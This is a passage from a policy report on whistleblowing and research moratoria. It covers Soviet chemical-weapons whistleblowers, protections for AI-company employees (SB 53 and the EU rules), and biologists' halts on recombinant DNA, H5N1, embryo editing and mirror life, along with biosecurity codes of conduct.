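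Komadovsky and Burmistrova report in *Novichok scientist's 'deep regret' over his role in development of the deadly nerve agent* that Mirzayanov was a chemist who had spent 26 years at a Soviet, later Russian, institute that developed chemical weapons. According to NDTV's *What a Brave Russian Scientist Told Me About Novichok* (2018), the Soviet Union had renounced the production of chemical weapons under Gorbachev. The institute still kept working on new nerve agents, which became known as Novichoks. Mirzayanov's job was to keep traces of the chemicals from leaking into the air and waterways, where they might also have revealed the programme.

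Mirzayanov first objected through the institute's own channels, which failed. In 1991 he published a short article in a Moscow newspaper hinting at the programme. Only his employer and the KGB noticed it, according to his publisher's page, Outskirts Press' *Biography of Dr. Vil Mirzayanov*. The institute fired him. In September 1992 he and the chemist Lev Fedorov wrote an article in Moscow News. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms* summarises their allegation that Russia had tested extremely powerful binary weapons, which mix two chemicals to form the poison, in apparent violation of an agreement with the United States.

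Security officers arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets, although he had published no formulas. He spent 11 days in Moscow's Lefortovo prison and then was under house arrest. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016) reports that the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a secret retroactive decree to help the prosecution. The authorities also interrogated an American reporter who had covered the story. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994, after the American government protested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994). Komadovsky and Burmistrova credit a campaign by American scientists as well.

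That campaign suggests that professional codes could help people who report. The Australian microbiologists' code, for instance, requires members to support colleagues who get into trouble for following it. Such support came too late to keep Mirzayanov out of prison, but it may have shortened his ordeal.

Mirzayanov's warning had little effect on arms control. Negotiators finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention the same month his article appeared, and the inspectorate that might have investigated his claims did not exist until 1997. In Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia’s Novichok ‘conspiracy’*, Mirzayanov says the treaty's lists left out the Novichok agents because of Russian secrecy. Member states added them in 2019, 27 years after he spoke out.

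Both men provided what inspectors most need, a location and a description of the work, but they had no one with the authority to use it. Neither seems to have acted because of a professional code, and a code might have prompted them, or one of their colleagues, to speak sooner. Mirzayanov said that hundreds of other scientists had taken part in the same deception; most of them kept silent.

### Citizens as inspectors

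Some supporters of disarmament have wanted to make such reports a routine part of verification. In 1958 *Inspection for Disarmament*, a study edited by Seymour Melman at Columbia University, discussed "inspection by the people", in which ordinary citizens would help to expose secret weapons work. Rotblat developed the idea in 1993 under the name "societal verification". Under his proposal, a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would require every member state to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report suspected violations to an international authority. Scientists would have a special role because they could recognise suspicious purchases or notice when colleagues disappeared into secret work.

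Outsiders have occasionally drawn the right conclusion from such clues. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Volunteers and independent analysts have also studied commercial satellite images, which in 2021 revealed more than 100 new missile silos under construction in China. Satellite images are much less useful for finding a hidden laboratory, so societal verification still depends on insiders.

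A scientist who reports a secret weapons programme to an international authority is informing on her own country, and many people would consider that treason. Rotblat understood this, and in his Nobel lecture he called for a "loyalty to mankind" in addition to national loyalty, comparing it to the loyalty people already have to both family and nation. He did not explain what a scientist should do when the two loyalties conflict, as they do in this case.

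Secrecy can also stop people from learning that there is anything to report. Mirzayanov's institute was so secret that its staff could not say where they worked, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Managers also divide work so that each person sees only a part. During the Second World War, thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the atomic bomb without knowing what they were making. A biologist growing bacteria or a programmer making software more efficient might know just as little about what the work is for.

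People who know about a hidden weapons programme may be too frightened to speak. Rappert recounts that the mathematician Michael Atiyah told a UNESCO meeting in 1999 that biological weapons were easy to hide, and that scientists must be free to denounce such work without fear of reprisals. But a government hiding a weapons programme has a strong reason to ignore that right. For example, Chernomyrdin's decree changed the rules after Mirzayanov had spoken.

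Moving witnesses abroad has not solved the problem either. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to take Iraqi scientists and their families out of the country for interviews, but the inspectors never used it. Many scientists refused to talk to inspectors even inside Iraq unless an official was present or a tape recorder was running. An interview abroad could have endangered relatives who stayed behind, and a scientist with nothing to confess would not have confessed there either.

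The Soviet biological programme gives a rough idea of how rarely insiders speak out. If it really employed about 70,000 people, and about 18 years passed between its expansion and Pasechnik's defection, then there was one report that moved governments to act in roughly a million person-years of work. The staff was smaller in the early years, and most employees probably knew little about the programme's purpose, but the rate was still extremely low.

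### Protection for AI employees

People at AI companies in democracies who speak out risk much less than Vanunu or Mirzayanov did. They could lose their careers and savings, but probably not their freedom, unless the work is classified. In May 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

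The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks
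- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter proposed a code of conduct for employers. Joy had expected scientists to accept the personal harm that reporting might bring, whereas the letter's signatories wanted companies to reduce it.

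California turned part of this into law with SB 53. Developers of the most advanced models may not prevent certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report that a company has broken SB 53. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the company's response.

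SB 53 can therefore help verify a company's promise to stop if the promise is in its published safety framework, because an eligible employee can safely report a secret breach. But the special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors don't qualify, and an engineer on a secret training run might not either. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of the law, but it doesn't help if the company left the promise out of its framework and the work is legal.

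At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers to public safety or national security, even if no law had been broken. Companies could not use employment contracts to make workers sign these rights away. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

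Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential online channel for such reports in November 2025. However, the AI Act exempts systems developed only for military or national security purposes, and models developed solely for scientific research. These are two of the categories in which a government or company would be most likely to hide work it had promised to give up.

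Legal protection may encourage more insiders to report, but the number of insiders matters too, and AI could reduce it. Suppose that good laws and a strong code gave each person on a secret project a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, a far higher rate than in the Soviet programme. With 200 people on the project, the chance of at least one report within a year would be about 98%. If AI systems did most of the research and only ten people knew about the project, the chance would fall to about 18%.

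## What have biologists' own moratoria achieved?

Biologists have several times asked one another to stop a kind of research before any government required it. Such an agreed halt, usually temporary, is called a moratorium. Moratoria test the part of Joy's proposal that depends on refusal, because scientists who keep them give up work they could do, and at first nobody can punish them for continuing.

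### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put the genes of a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked researchers everywhere to defer the experiments that seemed most dangerous until an international conference could discuss them. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

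Any molecular biologist with the right enzymes could have ignored the appeal, although few laboratories had the skill to do the experiments in 1974. The signatories could not punish anyone, but they were making the same sacrifice they asked of others. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique the year before.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that many scientists protested against the moratorium but that it was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. It is also weak evidence about secret work. The Soviet Union was then setting up Biopreparat, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons, and an appeal in scientific journals was unlikely to influence it.

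The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, 134 scientists met at Asilomar in California with a few lawyers and 18 reporters, by Time's count. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that increased with the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need stronger physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists would still put off the most dangerous experiments. The conference's published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), also stressed how much the techniques could contribute to basic biology. Most participants wanted to resume the work safely, and few wanted to give up the technology.

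In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines for the scientists it funded. Scientists who had observed the moratorium out of respect for colleagues now had to follow the guidelines to keep their grants. Universities set up committees to check that each project took the right precautions. Under the current guidelines, an institution must register its committee with NIH and report significant violations and accidents within 30 days.

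Funding conditions made it possible to punish scientists who broke the rules, but in the two best-known cases they did not help anyone find the violation. In 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, working on the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said that they had destroyed the material, and the public learned of the violation months later from a journalist. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to try to treat two patients in Italy and Israel, without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and his post as head of department.

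The rules also left out anyone who did not need NIH's money. Boyer had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two months before NIH issued them. Congress considered extending the rules to private laboratories but never did, and most companies said they would comply voluntarily. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules binding on every laboratory within its limits.

This gap still exists because the guidelines are a condition of NIH funding and apply only to institutions that receive it, as NIH (2026) explains in a comparison of its current and proposed rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins but would still apply only to institutions that NIH funds.

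### Bird flu

In late 2011, scientists announced that they had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and critics feared that the new virus could escape or that someone could copy it.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers declared a 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on further experiments with the more transmissible viruses already made. The signatories included the leaders of both teams that had made those viruses, who were among the people most able to continue the work. They extended the pause to about a year. Any of the few well-equipped laboratories that worked on H5N1 could have broken it without penalty, but none is known to have done so. The signatories also had a practical motive to stop, because governments were considering stricter controls.

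The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, except where governments or funders had not yet settled their rules. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the US government published two sets of new rules the following month. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, report that American funding for work on H5N1 and 14 other agents now came with extra requirements. Funding conditions had replaced a voluntary halt, as they had with recombinant DNA.

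The government began the next pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. NIH halted about 20 projects and later exempted roughly half. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

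NIH had to decide which experiments the pause covered, and it relied on scientists to report surprises. In 2016 it ruled that a bat coronavirus project run by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation, with partners in Wuhan could go ahead. EcoHealth had to stop and report if a modified virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which mice became sicker than expected, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have caused the pandemic. In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

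On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research (work that gives a pathogen harmful new properties) until they had a new policy. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without one. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says that NIH paused 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics.

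The new policy finally appeared in July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Earlier rules had used lists of agents, but this one applies to any biological agent. It works as follows:

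1. The lead scientist states in writing whether a proposal might fall under the ban, and the institution certifies the statement.
2. An independent federal body reviews borderline proposals before an agency can fund them. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no such concern.
3. A scientist whose work unexpectedly crosses the line must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.
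4. Violators can lose their current grants and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy has more elements of a verification system than either voluntary pause had, because scientists make declarations, reviewers may check them, and false ones carry penalties. If reviewers audited a full quarter of the declarations every year, a scientist who filed one false declaration a year would have about a 58% chance of being audited at least once within three years (1 − 0.75³). However, auditing paperwork would not necessarily reveal what happened in the laboratory, and the policy does not provide for routine laboratory visits by federal inspectors.

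Private research mostly remains outside the policy. Institutions that receive federal money must report risky work they do with other funds, but the policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks. According to a footnote, stopping all such work would take a new law. Purely computational research is also exempt, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

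Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be applied in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall, quoted by Huxiu, pointed out that researchers do experiments because they cannot predict the results. McGinnis had made a similar objection to Joy's oath. The tuberculosis projects suggest that the critics have a point, since a funder unsure which work the policy covers can halt a good deal of research that nobody thinks will start a pandemic.

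NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agency issues its own requirements, which were due in mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still told researchers to watch for that guidance.

### Gene-edited children

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child and its descendants inherit the change. Before 2018 it was widely understood that nobody should start a pregnancy this way, but there was no formal moratorium. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement. A committee of the US National Academies was more permissive in 2017, suggesting that trials might one day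 be acceptable under strict conditions. Many countries had laws against heritable editing, while China had health ministry rules, dating from 2003, that carried no criminal penalty.

Far more people could have broken this understanding than could have made a new flu virus. The editing tool CRISPR was cheap, thousands of laboratories used it, and fertility clinics routinely handled embryos.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced at a second summit in Hong Kong that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, Lulu and Nana. His aim was to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Provincial investigators later said that he had raised the money himself, used a forged ethics certificate and deliberately avoided supervision. That same week a journal published ethical principles for embryo editing that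 He had helped to write, but it later retracted them because he had not disclosed his experiment.

Several scientists outside China had known what He was doing. According to the Associated Press, in April 2018 he emailed Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised his company, about the pregnancy. Mello objected and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser until after the births became public. Matthew Porteus of Stanford said he had strongly criticised the plan when He described it to him that February. Stanford investigated and cleared Porteus and two colleagues, finding that they had raised serious concerns with He and had taken no part in the work.

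None of these people alerted the public or the Chinese authorities before the births. Their silence is a bad sign for Joy's proposal, because reporting would have harmed them far less than it harmed Vanunu or Mirzayanov. They disapproved of the work, lived in a democracy and had secure careers. But they had heard about it in confidence, and some believed that He might listen to them. It was also unclear whom they should tell. In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended creating a channel for confidential reports of unethical genome editing.

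He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for illegal medical practice. Two collaborators received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The punishment was much harsher than losing a grant, but the police could act only because he had publicly announced what he had done.

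The old understanding survived the breach, though scientists still disagree about its terms. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) because companies had begun to promote the technology. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) describes two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, neither of which would say which diseases it meant to prevent. A third, Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions.

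Some leading specialists refused to help. When Manhattan Genomics approached Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher, he replied "I encourage you to stop", according to Cybertechmag (2025). Preventive could not get at least one important research group to collaborate, although its founder, Lucas Harrington, said that most scientists he spoke to were enthusiastic about embryo editing or accepted it as inevitable. Manhattan Genomics did find other experts to advise it, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* reports that they included a prominent fertility doctor and two biologists from a major primate research centre.

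Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 (Undark, 2026). The companies cited lack of money and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Refusals by specialists may have made it harder to raise money, but neither company said so. The law is a clearer obstacle. Flinn (2025) notes in *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* that the United States, most of Europe and many other countries forbid heritable genome editing. The US ban is a clause in the annual budget that stops the drug regulator from considering applications, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

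Laboratory research on embryos has continued because most of these restrictions concern pregnancies. In June 2026, after a team at Columbia University released work on a more precise method, the biologist Paul Knoepfler called for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing because the science was developing so quickly (Knoepfler 2026, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also want to wait at least ten years, citing the lack of medical need, the technique's unproven safety, and unresolved questions about ethics and governance.

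### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses just one form of each. A mirror organism would be a cell built from the opposite forms. It might work like an ordinary cell, but other organisms' defences might not recognise it.

Scientists raised the danger of mirror life in 1992, but research agencies later funded work towards mirror cells. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a workshop in February 2019 at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as a promising idea for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that the foundation awarded $4 million to a mirror-cell project that year and that Chinese and European agencies supported related research.

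In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be a grave threat to human health and ecosystems, as Smithsonian magazine reported. Creating such bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of them. They argued that immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria might all fail against a mirror bacterium, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and crops. They recommended that nobody make one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Research on mirror molecules could continue, because these can make durable drugs and cannot reproduce.

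Other researchers think the warning overstates the risk. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly with natural ones. He also questioned raising the alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the biochemist David Perrin points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He argues that several common antibiotics should still work against mirror bacteria, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others.

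The evidence is mixed. Computer simulations from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, suggested that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Ireland calls the claim about immune systems less certain, and the centre is offering grants for experiments on immunity and antibiotics that would not help anyone make a mirror cell. Perrin's evidence concerns molecules, and nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without first making one. The case for a halt therefore rests on how bad the outcome would be if the warning were right, and on the lack of any strong reason to make the organism.

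No laboratory can yet break the halt on creating mirror life. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the first mirror organism perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Scientists writing for Think Global Health believed that all research intended to create mirror bacteria had stopped. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, though this may refer to goals since dropped. Outsiders know only what scientists have chosen to announce.

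By late 2026 scientific bodies had made recommendations, and funders had begun to act on them:

- **Scientists at a 2025 conference** marking 50 years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it posed no severe risk.
- **UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee** recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- **The UN's scientific advisory board** warned in March 2026 that progress could reduce the cost of making mirror life and widen the range of people able to try.
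- **The US National Academies** held a workshop but issued no consensus recommendation. They published its proceedings as National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).
- **Several American funders** refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.
- **The American government** included "creation of mirror organisms" in its July 2026 funding ban.

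No government had passed a law against the research by September, according to Huxiu. In February, Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not imposed even a narrow moratorium on work aimed directly at creating a mirror organism.

A wider moratorium would have to cover steps towards a mirror cell, and scientists disagree about which ones. They argue most about the mirror ribosome, a large molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins. It would make useful molecules easier to produce, but a mirror cell would also need one. Fady would prefer that nobody made it, though he could accept it if its makers never put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company working on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be drawn well short of the dangerous organism, because otherwise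 even a small breach would put the world at risk. A moratorium that included the ribosome would be safer, but it would also prohibit some useful and harmless work, so more people would have a reason to break it.

### Why some halts held

The four cases differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Able to do the work | Money | Commercial value | Agreement | Known breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
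| **Recombinant DNA, 1974–75** | Few laboratories | Mostly public grants | Little at first, huge later | Broad, for a short halt | None |
| **Bird flu, 2012–13** | Few, with special facilities | Mostly public grants | Little | Broad on pausing, not on the danger | None |
| **Heritable editing, since 2015** | Many laboratories, working with clinics | Public and private | Possibly large | Broad on "not yet", not on what comes next | He Jiankui, 2018 |
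| **Mirror organisms, since 2024** | Nobody yet | Mostly public grants | Little, unlike mirror molecules | Broad on the organism, not on its parts | None |

The small number of capable laboratories fits the pattern best. The only known breach was in the field with the most people able to commit it, as the earlier calculation with 1,000 scientists would predict. People in a small field also know each other and notice when someone carries on, although He Jiankui's confidants noticed and this did not stop him.

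Shared funders cannot fully explain the two halts that held, since both began before the related funding rules existed. Funders may still have had some influence, because scientists who depended on NIH had good reason to think that defying a prominent appeal would hurt their next application, whereas He Jiankui had found other money. Funders matter more after a moratorium, when they can make the rules last, though only for the scientists they fund.

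The effect of commercial value on moratoria is harder to judge. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended before companies had much at stake, so nobody knows whether it would have survived once they did. He Jiankui hoped to build a business in embryo editing, but he also wanted scientific fame. The embryo-editing companies closed before it became clear whether investors would tolerate a long halt.

Real agreement among scientists helped most when they agreed to something limited. The 1974 moratorium was to last until a conference, and the flu researchers initially committed to 60 days. The 2015 statement on embryo editing had no end date and named nobody to decide when its conditions had been met, so He Jiankui could persuade himself that they had. The proposed ten-year moratorium would set an end date but leave open who decides what happens afterwards.

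The evidence from all four cases is also biased towards violators who want credit. An academic who breaks a moratorium usually does it to publish, and publishing exposes the breach, as He's announcement did. A weapons laboratory or a company protecting a trade secret has no such reason to reveal a breach. The lack of known violations in 1974 and 2012 is therefore decent evidence that academics who wanted credit complied, but almost no evidence about secret programmes.

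In both completed moratoria, scientists stopped for a limited time and then resumed under rules, rather than giving the work up. Mirror life is the only one of the four cases in which many leading researchers want to give up the end product indefinitely. They have the advantage that nobody can make it yet, but that advantage will shrink as the methods improve.

One proposal would preserve the moratorium on mirror cells by controlling supplies. Companies could sell pieces of mirror DNA with a few genes but refuse orders that approached a whole genome. Laboratories that could not make long mirror DNA themselves would then be unable to build a mirror cell, whether or not they supported the moratorium. Companies would have to screen orders far more reliably than most did in the 1918 influenza test.

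## How have written codes of conduct worked in biology?

Unlike a moratorium, which covers a few named experiments, a written code applies to everything a scientist does, including work that nobody has thought of pausing. Governments turned to codes for biologists soon after their talks on biological weapons inspections collapsed in 2001. In November 2002 the BWC's members agreed on topics for a series of annual meetings. The topic for 2005 was "the content, promulgation, and adoption of codes of conduct for scientists" (Pearson, *A Code of Conduct for the Life Sciences*, 2004). According to Science in Parliament's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons* (2013), the members neither aimed nor expected to write, negotiate or adopt a code that year.

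Biologists had meanwhile begun to worry that honest research could help someone make a weapon. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus and found, to their surprise, that the new virus killed even vaccinated mice. Someone might be able to alter smallpox in the same way. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the biologist Gerald Fink, proposed that seven kinds of experiment should need approval in advance. They were experiments that would:

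- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen more transmissible
- change which species a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen to evade diagnosis or detection
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee also wanted a national board to oversee such work. The US government set up an advisory board, which formed a working group on codes of conduct in 2005 and published advice on writing them in 2007, according to NIH (2013).

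Joy wanted scientists to expose colleagues who were secretly breaking a ban. The Fink committee was mainly concerned with scientists who were breaking no ban but had not considered how others might use their results. Most of the codes that followed were written with these scientists in mind.

### Complement or substitute?

Supporters saw codes as a useful addition to other measures. The Royal Society (2005), Britain's science academy, thought even drafting a code was valuable because it made people aware of the problem. The Dutch government called a code useful but not sufficient. Its *Development of a Code of Conduct on Biosecurity* (2008) quoted a remark from an American workshop that a code "can make good people better" but would probably have little effect on malicious ones. The government was therefore also tightening laboratory security, staff screening and export controls. On this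 view, codes and inspections serve different purposes, since inspectors look for people who have already decided to cheat.

One reason to think codes were a substitute for verification is their timing. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, suggested codes of ethics on the day he rejected the inspection protocol. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, find it hard to avoid concluding that "two decades have been wasted". They quote Mahley's 2010 account, in which he wrote that the protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders. Officials had worked out what was wrong with other countries' proposals but had not done the work needed to offer better ones. Codes were convenient because they required little and bound no government.

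That is a fair criticism of the diplomacy, but it does not show that codes displaced inspections. The United States opposed returning to verification until 2022, and nothing suggests it would have changed its position sooner if the 2005 meetings had discussed something else. Malcolm Dando had argued for the protocol and then spent years promoting codes. But codes were less useful without inspectors, because a biologist who wanted to report her government's secret programme had no international inspectorate to tell.

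### The Dutch code

In 2005 a global network of science academies published five principles for anyone writing a code, and 68 academies had endorsed them by 2008. The principles included both of Joy's duties: scientists should tell the appropriate authorities about any violation of the BWC they learn of, and they should refuse research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind". The word "only" makes the duty to refuse very narrow, because almost any experiment on a pathogen might also help someone develop a vaccine.

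The Dutch education ministry asked the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences to turn these principles into a national code, which the academy presented in October 2007. It has ten rules for scientists, laboratories, funders, publishers and others:

- **Awareness:** teach the risks of misuse, and cover them regularly in journals and on websites.
- **Research and publication:** look for dual-use risks before and during a project, weigh them against the expected results, and reduce the risk that a publication will help someone misuse the work.
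- **Accountability:** report any suspected misuse to "the competent persons or commissions", and make sure that whistleblowers do not suffer for it.
- **Security:** protect sensitive communications, screen staff and visitors, and check who transports and receives dangerous materials.

These rules leave the hardest decisions to researchers, who must weigh risks against results without guidance on when the risk is too great. The code does not say who the competent persons are, and it sets no penalties. The academy wrote it as an advisory code, mainly to raise awareness. Drafting it did raise awareness on a small scale, because the academy consulted a group of researchers and policymakers, most of whom knew about laboratory accidents but had never considered deliberate misuse.

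The academy put the code online and organised debates with companies and funders. Government funding agencies agreed to ask every grant applicant to refer to it. But by November 2011 the academy had stopped actively promoting the code, and nobody knew how much it had raised awareness, according to Stemerding, Murdock and colleagues (2011), in *Implementing biosecurity in (bio-)scientific research in the Netherlands*.

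The code had just met its first serious test. That September Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, announced one of the bird flu results that led to the research pause of 2012. The announcement also started a dispute about publication that the code could not settle:

1. In December 2011 the American advisory board recommended leaving out details that someone could misuse. It dropped its objection the following March, after the authors had revised their papers.
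2. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing, under European rules meant to stop the spread of weapons. Nobody had applied these rules to a life-science manuscript before.
3. Erasmus applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. The paper appeared in *Science* in June.
4. Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013. In March 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling on the ground that the case should never have been heard, since Erasmus already had its licence. The courts therefore left open whether the government could demand one.

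The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences reviewed the episode in *Improving biosecurity* (2013). It partly credited the code for the researchers' good understanding of the dual-use risks, but concluded that a code was not a sufficient basis for a policy that everyone would support. The code did not clearly require Fouchier's team to refrain from the experiment, and they went ahead despite knowing the risks because they thought it would help the world prepare for a pandemic.

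The academy also conducted a limited survey of potential users. Its provisional findings were that experienced researchers were more likely than doctoral students to know about the code, and that people disagreed about whether it was meant to raise awareness or to replace legislation. The academy recommended an expert committee that researchers could consult about risky projects. Five years later, one of the code's drafters, van der Bruggen (2018), told a BWC meeting that life scientists' awareness was still limited. The code is still used as guidance. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam directs researchers to a government biosecurity office that offers it alongside an online tool for spotting dual-use risks.

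### What biologists knew

The most detailed evidence on awareness comes from seminars that Dando ran with Brian Rappert. *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert, 2005) describes 25 of them, held between October 2004 and May 2005 at universities in Britain and one in Germany. Most had fewer than 40 participants, who were life science staff and students. Earlier interviews had suggested that many scientists would not understand a questionnaire about dual-use research, so Dando and Rappert presented real cases, including the mousepox experiment, and recorded the discussion.

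They found that it would be "extremely unusual" for more than 10% of an audience to have heard of the mousepox experiment. Participants almost never mentioned the Biological Weapons Convention, and those who did rarely understood it. Few thought that research like theirs contributed to the threat from biological weapons.

Many participants also thought restrictions were pointless because someone else would do the experiment anyway. One compared stopping such work to "trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning". Scientists who believe this are less likely to refuse such work themselves, because refusal depends on expecting colleagues to refuse too. Participants sometimes combined this belief with the conflicting argument that publishing was safe because other laboratories would struggle to repeat the work from a paper. They also objected that a review system would inconvenience honest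 scientists and miss the dangerous ones, who would not submit their plans.

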